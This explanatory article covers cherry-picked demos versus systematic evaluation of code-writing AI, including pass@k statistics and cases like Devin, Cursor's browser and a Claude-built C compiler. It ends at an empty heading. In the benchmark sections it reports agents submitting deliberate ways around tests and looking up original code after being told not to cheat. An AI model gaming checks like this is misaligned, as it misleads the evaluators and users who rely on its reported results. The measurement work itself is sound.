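# Cherry-picked demonstrations and systematic evaluation of AI systems that write programs

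## Code-writing systems and the ways they are shown and tested

Neural program synthesis is the use of neural networks to write computer programs. A person supplies a specification, such as an English description, examples of inputs and outputs, or a set of tests, and the system returns code. The leading systems today are large language models, which learn from large collections of text and code and generate text piece by piece.

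The public usually sees showcase outputs from these systems, such as a video of a game that a model built from a one-sentence prompt. Researchers rely more on systematic evaluation, in which they fix a set of tasks in advance, check every answer automatically and count failures as well as successes. The two can give very different impressions of the same system, even when both are accurate, because of choices people make before presenting the results.

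### From proofs to coding agents

Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, defines program synthesis as developing an algorithm that meets a specification or a set of constraints. Work on it predates neural approaches. The biographical profile *Herbert A. Simon* describes Simon's Heuristic Compiler of 1961 as apparently the first system with simple program synthesis abilities. For many years afterwards, researchers took program synthesis to mean deduction, according to the course notes in MIT's *Lecture 25*.

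*A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) describes how to derive programs from proofs. The specification states what a program should achieve, but not how. For sorting, it is roughly "given a list *l*, find a list *z* that is a permutation of *l* in nondecreasing order." The system then tries to prove that such a *z* exists for every legal input. The proof has to be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find *z*, and the system extracts the program from it. A program derived this way meets its specification on every legal input, so there is no need to measure how often it works. But someone has to write the specification in logic, and a machine has to find the proof. Manna and Waldinger had not implemented the method when they published the memo.

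Other researchers started from examples. FlashFill, a non-neural method that Microsoft built into Excel, infers from examples how to compute one spreadsheet column from the others. It searches a domain-specific language, a small programming language with few operations, because a full language such as C++ allows far too many candidate programs. Researchers then used neural networks to guide this kind of search. In one example from *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016), the input is a list of positive and negative integers and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The outputs are all negative, divisible by 4 and in decreasing order. From such patterns, a network estimates how likely each of 34 functions is to appear in the program, and a conventional search tries the likely ones first. The search can then find the correct program, which keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them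 by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. The guidance made the search about ten times faster or more on problems comparable to the simplest ones on programming competition websites. RobustFill, a system from 2017, had the network write the program itself.

Examples constrain a program much less than a logical specification does. The pairs 3→9, 5→25 and 9→81 fit both a program that squares its input and a table with three entries. A synthesis system therefore has to choose among all the programs that agree with its examples, and it often chooses the shortest. Agreement with a few examples is weak evidence that a program does the intended job, and testing code on a limited number of inputs has the same weakness.

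Language models broadened both the kinds of descriptions that code-writing systems could work from and the languages they could write in. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) gave models a short English description and a few test cases and had them write Python, a general-purpose language of a kind that had mostly been out of reach. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, which they trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, the largest public host of software projects. A version of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

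Those models wrote a piece of code and stopped, whereas a coding agent works on a task over many steps. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model inside a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* presents the same structure for the company's current agent, Codex, which shares its name with the 2021 model. Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin are also coding agents. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, passes it the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, for example to open a file or run the tests, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The loop continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit. An agent's score therefore always reflects both the model and the scaffold, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

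### Samples, chance and tests

A prompt consists of the request, the scaffold's instructions, and any files or examples the model receives before it writes. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of text or code) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A sample is one complete answer or, for an agent, one whole attempt from the request to the finished code. If someone submits the same prompt again, the software may draw a different token early on, which may change the rest of the program. The differences can grow with agents, because an early mistake changes the files that later steps build on.

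A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at *T* = 1, the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16 at *T* = 0.5, and about 0.99 and 0.01 at *T* = 0.2. Low temperatures suit a user who wants one dependable answer, while higher ones suit a user who will generate many answers and needs only one to be right. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a mid-sized Codex model was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100 attempts.

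Training data is the material the model learned from. If it includes a test problem or its solution, researchers call this contamination. The model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, in which case its success is poor evidence of how well it would do on new problems.

Programmers check code with unit tests. Each test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. One problem from the Codex study requires a function that adds the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the function should return 12.

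A system that can see the tests can write a program that passes them by storing the expected answers. Austin and colleagues put three tests in each prompt, which made this possible, but when they tried further test cases, the models' solutions passed those too, with occasional exceptions. Hidden tests, which the system cannot see while it writes, prevent it from storing the answers. They still allow false passes, where a wrong program happens to be right on every input tested, and false fails, where the tests demand a detail that a correct program need not have.

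One task that recurs throughout the research is writing a function from its name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, consists of 164 short problems of this kind in Python. A sample counts as correct if it passes all the unit tests for its problem. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to ordinary software work. It contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 real Python projects, which average 438,000 lines of code. The system receives a report and the project's code from before the human fix. It has to edit the code so that it passes the tests that the human fix made pass, without breaking the project's other tests.

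In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. By January 2026, according to Anthropic, the leading models exceeded 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a revised subset of those tasks. OpenAI stopped using that version a month later, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

### Where selection enters

Selection can enter at seven points: the task, the prompt, the sample, the run, the scoring rule, the comparison and the decision to publish. The effects add up. In an invented example, a developer asks a system for a to-do-list app and generates it ten times from the same prompt. She checks whether a user can add a task, tick it off and delete it, and whether the list is still there after the page reloads. Two of the apps pass every check, five fail only the reload check, and three do not open. On this evidence, a single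 attempt at her request succeeds about one time in five.

She chose the task with some care. To-do lists are a standard exercise for beginners and are very common in public code. She could have asked for something less common, such as an invoicing tool for a particular garage. Even small changes to a task can affect scores. When Austin and colleagues edited problems to remove ambiguities and odd requirements, their model's score on the same 100 problems rose from 63% to 79%. Selection can also lower scores. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) picked 100 tasks in large, unfamiliar projects because they were difficult for current models, so the scores probably understate performance on an average day's work.

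Her prompt was the third she had tried, and it named a programming framework that a newcomer would not have known to mention. In the SWE-bench study, the prompt included whichever project files a keyword search found, and Claude 2, then the best model, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% when the researchers supplied the files the human repair had changed, and 5.9% when they also cut those files down to the lines around the changes. Jimenez and colleagues present the higher figures only as an analysis, because an engineer facing a new bug does not know in advance which files to change.

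She picks the better-looking of the two complete apps among the ten samples and records a video of it. The caption, "built from a single prompt", is true. But such an output shows little about how often the model produces one, as Chen and colleagues illustrate. They print three HumanEval problems, each with a correct answer from Codex and the chance that a single sample passes the tests: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The three answers look equally good, so without these figures a reader could not tell that a correct answer to the last problem comes up only about once in 200 attempts.

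A run here is one pass through all the tasks under one group of settings. The developer leaves out an earlier batch of ten, made at a higher temperature, that contained no working app. Published evaluations contain milder versions of this selection. Jimenez and colleagues tried Claude 2 with three limits on the amount of project code in the prompt, got 1.96%, 1.87% and 1.22%, and reported the best as their main result. They also printed all three results, so a reader can see that the choice made little difference. Chen and colleagues used the best of several temperatures for two rival models, which favoured those models.

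The scoring rule can move the result further than any of this, even when the apps stay exactly the same:

| Rule | Result for the same ten apps |
|---|---|
| An app succeeds if it passes all four checks | 2 of 10 apps (20%) |
| The reload check does not count | 7 of 10 apps (70%) |
| Every passed check earns credit | 23 of 40 checks (57.5%) |
| The task is solved if at least one app succeeds | 1 of 1 task (100%) |
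| The task is solved only if all ten apps succeed | 0 of 1 task (0%) |

Researchers call the first of these measures pass@1, the share of tasks that a single sample solves, averaged over samples. The last two are pass@k and pass^k, here with *k* = 10. Real evaluations show similar gaps. Under Pigott's grading, which gives partial credit, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. But on 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

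The developer then shows her best app next to an older system's first attempt. Both recordings are genuine, but the newer system had ten chances and the older one had only one. The choice of which system to compare against also matters. Chen and colleagues compared Codex with the largest free model from Tabnine, a maker of code-completion tools, so the comparison doesn't show how a paid product would have done. Pigott ran all seven models in the same harness, which removed one source of unequal treatment.

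The last stage of selection is the decision to publish. If all ten apps had failed, the developer would have posted nothing. Other people were trying other requests that week, and their failures also went unpublished. This selection is the hardest to detect, because a viewer can ask one developer how many attempts she made but cannot ask the people who never posted. It can happen without anyone intending to mislead.

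Some selection is harmless because the user can repeat it. Anyone can open ten generated to-do apps and keep one that works, so the best of ten is a fair guide to what a user can get, if generating ten takes little time and money. A user cannot repeat oracle selection, in which someone picks the best sample using knowledge of the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues give the example of autocomplete, where the program should offer one suggestion and there are no tests for choosing it.

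### Three questions about a system

A single success in the developer's video is enough to show that the system can do the task at all, provided that no person finished the code by hand and the model did not copy a stored solution. Failure is harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task itself is usually broken.

A video, however good it is, cannot show how often the system succeeds. Measuring that requires tasks that nobody chose for their success and a count of every attempt, including the three apps that did not open. The pass@1 metric measures this typical performance, but someone who needs the system to work every time will care more about pass^k. Anthropic similarly distinguishes testing whether an agent can do a task at all from testing whether it still does so reliably.

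Neither measurement covers how long a person needs to find and repair the failures, which matters most to whether the result is useful in practice. A system that builds a working to-do app one time in five may save its user an afternoon, because a broken app is obvious within a minute. But a system that edits payroll software correctly nine times in ten may create more work than it saves if an accountant finds the faulty edit months later. A project's maintainers may also not want code that passes its tests. Pigott's graders partly address this by checking for faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge a change, but they do not record how long a maintainer would need to review it.

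## Four public demonstrations and what later tests found

A public demonstration of a code-writing system can show that the system sometimes succeeds at a task, but not how often, just as a medical case report on a single patient can show that a drug sometimes has an unexpected side effect. Even then, readers need to know exactly what succeeded. In the four cases below, that became clearer once other people ran the code, used the system or measured a related model.

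### GPT-3's web pages, July 2020

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on general web text, not specifically to program. In the summer of 2020 the company let invited users try it, and one of them, Sharif Shameem, posted a demonstration that spread widely. He typed a description of a web page, GPT-3 wrote the code in JSX (a notation for laying out web pages and apps), and his tool displayed the page. Soon afterward he had GPT-3 generate small working apps.

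Shameem was fairly open about his method. In a post of 13 July, which AIhub reproduces, he explained that he had written two samples to show GPT-3 what he wanted, and that it then formatted the others properly, with "a few exceptions" such as tables whose code ran past a limit of 512 tokens. But the post contains no count of attempts, and he judged the results himself. Page layouts are easy to judge generously, because a page with a button slightly out of place still looks like a success.

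Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a newsletter round-up from that summer, lists two more developers who had GPT-3 generate interface code, which makes it unlikely that Shameem's pages were a fluke. But the list is weak evidence of how often such attempts worked, because people had posted the outputs they liked and the newsletter then collected "some of the coolest demos" from those posts.

The data scientist Max Woolf published a caution the same week, and Willison (2020) quoted it on his blog on 18 July. Woolf had used GPT-3 to generate tweets and estimated that 30–40% of them were usable as comedy, up from 5–10% with its predecessor, GPT-2. He called the implied failure rate of 60–70% "patently unsuitable for a production application." His figures describe jokes that he graded himself, not how often GPT-3 wrote working code. But his reasoning also applies to code, because writing it by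 hand may be quicker if a usable result takes three attempts on average.

A year later, the Codex study by Chen and colleagues tested models systematically on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. According to the abstract, GPT-3 solved 0% of them. This result does not refute Shameem's video, because it concerns a different model. The study's main chart labels the model that solved nothing as GPT-12B. That model has 12 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as the largest public model, which people used for the demonstrations.

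The conditions also differed. Shameem's prompt included two worked samples, while the HumanEval prompts gave only the start of a function and a description of what it should do. Chen and colleagues drew the samples for that chart at temperature 0.8, which works better for many attempts than for one. They also asked for Python functions and checked them with unit tests, whereas Shameem asked for layouts and checked them by eye.

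The 0% therefore does not show that the public GPT-3 would have failed the same test. Chen and colleagues write that GPT-3 produced simple programs from Python descriptions in their early experiments. Their results do suggest that training on general text was a weak basis for writing correct code. Some of the smaller GPT models stayed near 0% even with 100 attempts per problem. At the same 12-billion-parameter size, Codex, which was trained further on code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. In 2020 there was little evidence that GPT-3 could write dependable code, although people who took the demonstrations as a sign of what was coming were right within a year.

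### Devin, March 2024

Cognition, a startup with $21 million in funding, introduced Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer. Devin was an early coding agent with its own browser, code editor and command line, and users gave it work through chat. In the best-known launch video, it took on a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and got a machine-learning project running without human help. Only selected users had access at first, so most viewers could not try it.

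But they could look up the job. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the client's original posting. The client had asked for instructions for running the software on a rented Amazon server, and Devin had not produced them. Some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written itself. Brown got the software running in a little over half an hour, while the times visible in the video suggested that Devin had worked for hours. Devin did get the software to run, so the video was evidence of a real ability, but Cognition had presented it as a completed freelance job.

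Cognition also published a benchmark score, which attracted much less criticism. It ran Devin on 570 SWE-bench tasks, a quarter of the benchmark chosen at random, and Devin resolved 79 of them, or 13.86%. Because the sample was random, the result is a fair estimate of Devin's score on the full set, to within about three percentage points. Cognition described the result as roughly three times the previous best, which was Claude 2's 4.8%. Claude 2 had been given the right files for that score, while Devin had to find them itself. Cognition could have claimed a sevenfold improvement over the 1.96% that Claude 2 scored without that help.

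The most detailed early account by outside users came from Answer.AI, a small AI research company. Husain, Flath and Whitaker, in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), describe giving Devin 20 tasks from their own work. They list every task, including the failures:

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
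| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All 20 tasks | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin did the first task well, copying data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour with only a few minutes of a person's attention. A video of this task alone would have been as impressive as Cognition's. Some of the later failures took up a lot of time. One team member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. On another task, Devin spent more than a day trying to do something that the hosting service does not support. The team finished one of the failed tasks with Cursor, a code editor in which a person directs the model step by step.

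Three successes in 20 is a rate of 15%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If Devin's true success rate were 38%, a team that tried 20 tasks would see three or fewer successes only about one time in 40, and three or more would be about equally rare if the true rate were 3%. Three successes are also too few to show what kind of task suited Devin, so it is unsurprising that the team could find no pattern.

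The testers chose the 20 tasks, although the interval reflects only chance variation and treats them as a random sample of some larger body of work. At least seven of the 14 failures involved FastHTML or nbdev, programming tools that Answer.AI's staff work on and that are much less common than the alternatives. A company that used more common tools might have had better results. The grading also required judgement. The team counted the research task as a success because the notes were useful, although the code in them was partly wrong, and it counted the impossible hosting task as inconclusive.

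Even so, the 15% is close to the 13.86% that Cognition published at launch. The agreement is partly luck, because the tasks were so different and the interval is so wide. But a reader who relied on the benchmark score rather than the videos would have expected Devin to fail most of the time, as it did in Answer.AI's tests.

Devin has improved since then. In November 2025 Cognition reported that customers had merged 67% of the code changes Devin proposed, up from 34% a year earlier. This figure isn't comparable with three in 20, because customers choose which tasks to give Devin and learn from experience what it does well, and the figure excludes attempts that never lead to a proposed change.

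### Cursor's browser, January 2026

In January 2026 the company behind Cursor tried a much larger project, with nobody directing the individual steps. Its post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working simultaneously on a web browser for close to a week and writing more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. On social media, Michael Truell, the company's chief executive, put the figure at more than three million lines. He wrote that the part of the browser that draws pages was "from-scratch" and that the browser "kind of" worked.

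Cursor published the code, but several people who downloaded it could not get it to compile. A programmer who writes under the name embedding-shapes pointed to dozens of compiler errors and to the project's automatic builds, which had been failing, and complained that Cursor had implied success without giving evidence. Many readers would assume from a screenshot and a line count that the browser at least ran, though Cursor had never stated that it was ready to use.

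Cursor repaired the build within days and added instructions. Simon Willison, the blogger who had quoted Woolf in 2020, then compiled the browser on his own computer and opened several websites. The pages were readable and mostly correct, with obvious glitches. Willison took the glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. Wilson Lin, the engineer who led the project, told Willison that the agents had been free to leave small errors for other agents to fix, because insisting on a working build after every change would have slowed all of them down.

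Truell's description also needed qualifying, because the browser used existing components for some of its work. These included QuickJS, which runs the JavaScript in web pages, and Taffy, which calculates parts of the layout.

The failed builds showed that the version Cursor first published did not work, but they were weak evidence about whether agents could write a browser at all. Willison's trial was better evidence, and it showed that agents could write a simple browser that displays most pages imperfectly.

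It was less clear what the hundreds of agents had contributed. Later that month, embedding-shapes used a single coding agent to build another browser in three days. Like Cursor's, it was written in Rust. It had about 20,000 lines of code, used no third-party Rust libraries, and could display basic web pages. Cursor's browser was at least 50 times as long. The two programs had different features, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it showed that the line count in the announcement was a poor measure of the achievement.

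### Anthropic's C compiler, February 2026

The following month Anthropic published a much fuller account of a similar project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It handles C, the language of most of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

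The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts on three processor families. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg, and passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried. These are much stronger checks than a screenshot. For example, a compiler that makes even rare mistakes is likely to produce a kernel that crashes.

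Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, says that he wrote none of the compiler's code and put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that the agents received. His scaffold ran each agent in an endless loop, starting a new session whenever one ended. An agent claimed a piece of work by writing a small file into a shared folder, and the others then left that piece alone. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes.

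His largest intervention came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent had worked on a different failing test or a different small program. The kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, the standard free C compiler, as a reference. His test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the search. Each agent could then look for a different bug. The demonstration is therefore evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do with an expert designing its working conditions and an excellent existing compiler to check against.

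Carlini published the compiler's limitations alongside its successes:

- It calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that stage took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so the demonstration video used GCC's.
- It fails on some projects and cannot yet replace a real compiler.
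- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are switched off.

He tried hard to remove several of these limitations and did not fully succeed.

Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access while they worked. The term usually means that the team has never seen the code it is replacing. Several C compilers have public source code, and Claude probably learned from some of them. This doesn't affect whether the model can produce a compiler, but it makes the project weaker evidence about programs with no public predecessors.

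Some outside programmers examined the code. The first problem they reported on the project's page was that the compiler failed on "hello world", the traditional first exercise in programming, because it could not find some standard files on their machines. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler framework, judged the compiler a competent textbook design. He also thought that some of the design choices served to pass the tests rather than to handle C programs in general. Carlini likewise writes that when nobody supervises the agents, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume that the job is done.

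Carlini does such projects to find out what models "can just barely achieve today" so that he can prepare for what they will do reliably later. This is the best argument for demonstrations in general. A benchmark of ordinary tasks is poorly suited to this purpose, because it may show nothing about a much harder task until some model first completes one. Carlini has given the compiler project to each model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The earlier failures make this success more informative, because they show that models could not do the task until recently.

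A single success does not show how soon success will become routine. On SWE-bench, systems went from almost always failing to often succeeding in a little over two years. But people remember the demonstrations that turned out to be early signs of progress and tend to forget those that led nowhere. It is also unknown whether Opus 4.6 would again have written a compiler that could build Linux if Carlini had started over with the same budget.

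### Building whole programs as a repeated test

In a talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, one of the people behind the benchmark SWE-Marathon asks whether case studies like these can become reproducible tests. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) takes several of its 20 tasks directly from public demonstrations. One, citing Carlini, is to write a C compiler in Rust. Two others, a spreadsheet program and a tool that analyses Java code, come from projects by Cursor. A fourth is to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites, as the internet company Cloudflare reported doing with AI in a week.

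The compiler task turns a demonstration into a test. The agent can check its work against more than 780 example programs. The final grading adds hidden programs, bringing the total to about 900, and compares the behaviour of each compiled program with that of the same program compiled by GCC. Another check looks for submissions that secretly call GCC to do the compiling, although the agent may use GCC as its assembler and linker, as Carlini did in his video. The compiler must get every program right to pass, so one with a 99% pass rate would fail on about nine programs and receive no credit.

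Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold and gave each one five attempts at every task, for a total of 1,300 attempts. No combination passed more than 30% of its attempts. The tasks are possible, since a person wrote a reference solution for each one. Estimates of how long an expert would need range from 40 to 400 hours. The agents had between two and ten hours and were not told their limit. They worked alone, while Carlini's 16 agents had two weeks and a person who improved their tests during the work. These low scores are therefore compatible with a success like his.

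Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed attempts and found that in 141 of them the software had crashed before the agent took a single step. If the headline score counts such crashes as failures, it understates what the agents can do.

Other failures would not have shown up in a video. In 10.2% of attempts, an agent handed in work that contained a deliberate way around the tests. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5. The checks caught all 132 cases that the researchers identified, though they note that some cheating may leave no trace. Ordinary tests can also miss serious faults. In one attempt to build a copy of the workplace chat service Slack, the server passed all its checks, but a second agent assigned to use the finished product in a browser found that people could not get past the registration window.

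*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses more tasks and gives the agents less guidance. In each of the 200 tasks, the agent receives a finished program and its documentation, but no source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It may run the original any number of times. The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg and the database SQLite. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), John Yang names Carlini's compiler as an inspiration and also mentions Cursor's browser. He says he wanted a larger set because "when you have one-offs, the settings don't necessarily transfer."

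When the benchmark launched in May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested fully solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the hidden tests on 3% of the tasks. A week later, GPT-5.5 became the first model to fully solve a task, according to Snorkel AI. The task, one of the easiest in the set, was to rebuild cmatrix, a small program that fills the screen with falling characters.

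A score of zero seems hard to reconcile with a compiler that can build Linux, but the scoring rule is part of the explanation. The typical ProgramBench task has 770 hidden tests, and the new program must pass all of them. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 less than half the time. The real odds are somewhat better, because a single fault often breaks several tests at once. Yang and colleagues argue that agents don't have to guess at odd behaviour, because they can discover any expected behaviour by running the original program. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command or option.

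Effort probably matters at least as much. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, about one five-thousandth of the cost of Carlini's compiler. It stopped well within the limits, making an average of 93 model calls per task when the rules allowed 1,000 steps. GPT 5.4 averaged only 16 calls. Carlini used an endless loop to prevent this kind of early stopping. ProgramBench therefore measures what a model does when a simple scaffold lets it decide when it has finished, while Carlini's project gives some idea of what is possible when the model has to keep going.

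MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, allows far more effort. Its agents also have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the code, and their programs must reproduce the original output exactly on both visible and hidden tests. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI runs each task three times and allows up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, although every model failed on the most complex programs. The same model solved none of the ProgramBench tasks. The two benchmarks use different programs and MirrorCode has some visible tests, so the larger budget may not explain the whole gap. Spending does differ greatly between the two, however, and Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours and $251 to solve one MirrorCode program.

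All these benchmarks share a weakness with the C compiler, because the programs that agents rebuild are mostly public already. Epoch AI tested whether models had memorised the MirrorCode programs. Models rebuilt several that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they seemed to have memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation does not explain most of the results, though it cannot rule out that memorisation helped. Internet access creates a more direct problem. When Yang and colleagues allowed it in a separate experiment and told the models not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts, mostly for looking up the original code. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, so the main benchmark blocks the internet completely.

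Newer benchmarks use tasks closer to the products shown in demonstrations. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, August 2026) extended SWE-Marathon to test whether a model can build an entire commercial web service. The second version of FrontierSWE followed in September, with 34 tasks that include rewriting Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Agents have up to 20 hours for each task and attempt it five times. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the main score is the average of the five attempts, and the benchmark's site also reports the best and the worst.

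## How picking the best of many attempts changes the result

An agent's best score over five attempts on FrontierSWE is never lower than its average score, and the gap between the two tends to widen with more attempts. Someone who keeps trying can therefore get an impressive output from a system that usually fails.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of solving a task on every attempt, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − *p*, so it fails all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that it succeeds at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

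For the three HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues printed with correct answers from Codex, the formula gives these chances of obtaining at least one correct answer:

| Success rate of one sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.17 | 84% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.005 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |

Picking the best of many attempts makes little difference on the easiest problem, because the model solves it nearly every time. On the hardest problem, a model that fails 199 times out of 200 has a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program within 100 tries, and a better than even chance within 139.

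Cost limits how many attempts anyone can choose from. Generating a hundred samples of a short function takes little time or money, but a hundred compilers like Carlini's would cost almost $2 million. So viewers have more reason to suspect that a web page or a small game was picked from many attempts than that a two-week project was.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts can share a cause of failure. Suppose an agent always succeeds when a certain download server is working and always fails when it is down, and the server works half the time. Ten attempts made in the same hour will all succeed or all fail. The chance of at least one success is 50%, whereas the formula gives 99.9%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyses such hidden shared conditions. It recommends that researchers inspect the attempts before treating them as independent if they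 all succeed together much more often than independent attempts would.

### What a viewer can learn from one success

A viewer sees a working program and wants to know how good the system is. In a simplified case, the system solves such tasks either half the time (*p* = 0.5) or one time in 20 (*p* = 0.05). The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the better system was than the worse one to produce what the viewer saw.

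| What the viewer knows | Chance with the better system | Chance with the weaker system | Odds favouring the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first attempt worked | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 |
| At least one of 10 attempts worked | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 to 1 |
| At least one of 50 attempts worked | almost 100% | 92% | 1.08 to 1 |

A viewer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be 91% confident that the system is the better one after seeing it succeed on its first attempt. She should be only 52% confident after seeing the best of 50 attempts, because nearly any system that can do the task at all would succeed at least once in 50.

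Viewers usually do not know how many attempts were made. If a viewer thinks a first attempt and the best of 50 are equally likely, the odds come to about 1.5 to 1. A developer who does not disclose the number therefore loses most of the evidence the video could have provided, even when it shows a first attempt.

A count of the successes can restore the evidence or reverse it, even though the video could be identical in either case. If the developer reports that three of ten attempts worked, the odds favour the better system by about 11 to 1, slightly higher than the odds after a successful first attempt. If only one of ten worked, the odds favour the weaker system by about 32 to 1, because a system that succeeds half the time would rarely do so badly.

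These effects concern how often a system succeeds. One genuine success still shows that the system can do the task, no matter how many attempts it took.

### Estimating pass@k

The metric pass@k applies the same idea to a whole benchmark, counting a task as solved if at least one of *k* samples passes the tests. If evaluators generate only *k* samples per task, luck affects the result a great deal, because each task counts as either solved or unsolved. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 samples per task, counted the correct ones, and used the counts to estimate pass@k for every *k* up to 100.

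If *c* of the *n* samples for a task are correct, their estimate for that task is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

In the earlier example, two of the ten to-do apps passed every check. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the ten apps, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these include only faulty apps. The other 196 include at least one working app, so the formula gives a pass@5 estimate of 196/252, or about 0.78.

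Two apps in ten worked, but setting *p* to 0.2 and calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 underestimates the chance that five different apps include a working one. The calculation is equivalent to putting each app back before picking the next, so the same faulty app can come up more than once. The five picks therefore often include fewer than five different apps, which leaves fewer chances of finding one that works.

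If the system's true success rate is exactly 20%, its true pass@5 is 67%, and the shortcut's lower figure is correct for this batch. But the developer does not know the true rate, and another batch of ten might contain no working apps, or one, or four. Averaged over all the batches that such a system could produce, the shortcut gives only 59%. The counting formula is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true 67%, because any five of the ten samples are themselves five independent attempts.

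The shortcut's error shrinks as the number of samples, *n*, grows, so a research team could raise its reported pass@5 by generating more samples, without changing the model. Chen and colleagues found that some error remained even when *n* was more than five times *k*.

A related mistake is to apply the formula to a benchmark's average score. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that pass@k must be calculated for each task before averaging, because the other order generally gives a different quantity. The largest Codex model solved an average of 28.8% of HumanEval problems with a single sample. If every problem had had that same chance of being solved, ten samples would have solved 97% of them. The actual figure was 46.8%, and even 100 samples solved only a little over 70%. Extra samples helped much less than the formula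 predicts from the average because the model found some problems easy and could almost never solve others.

### Equal averages and unequal reliability

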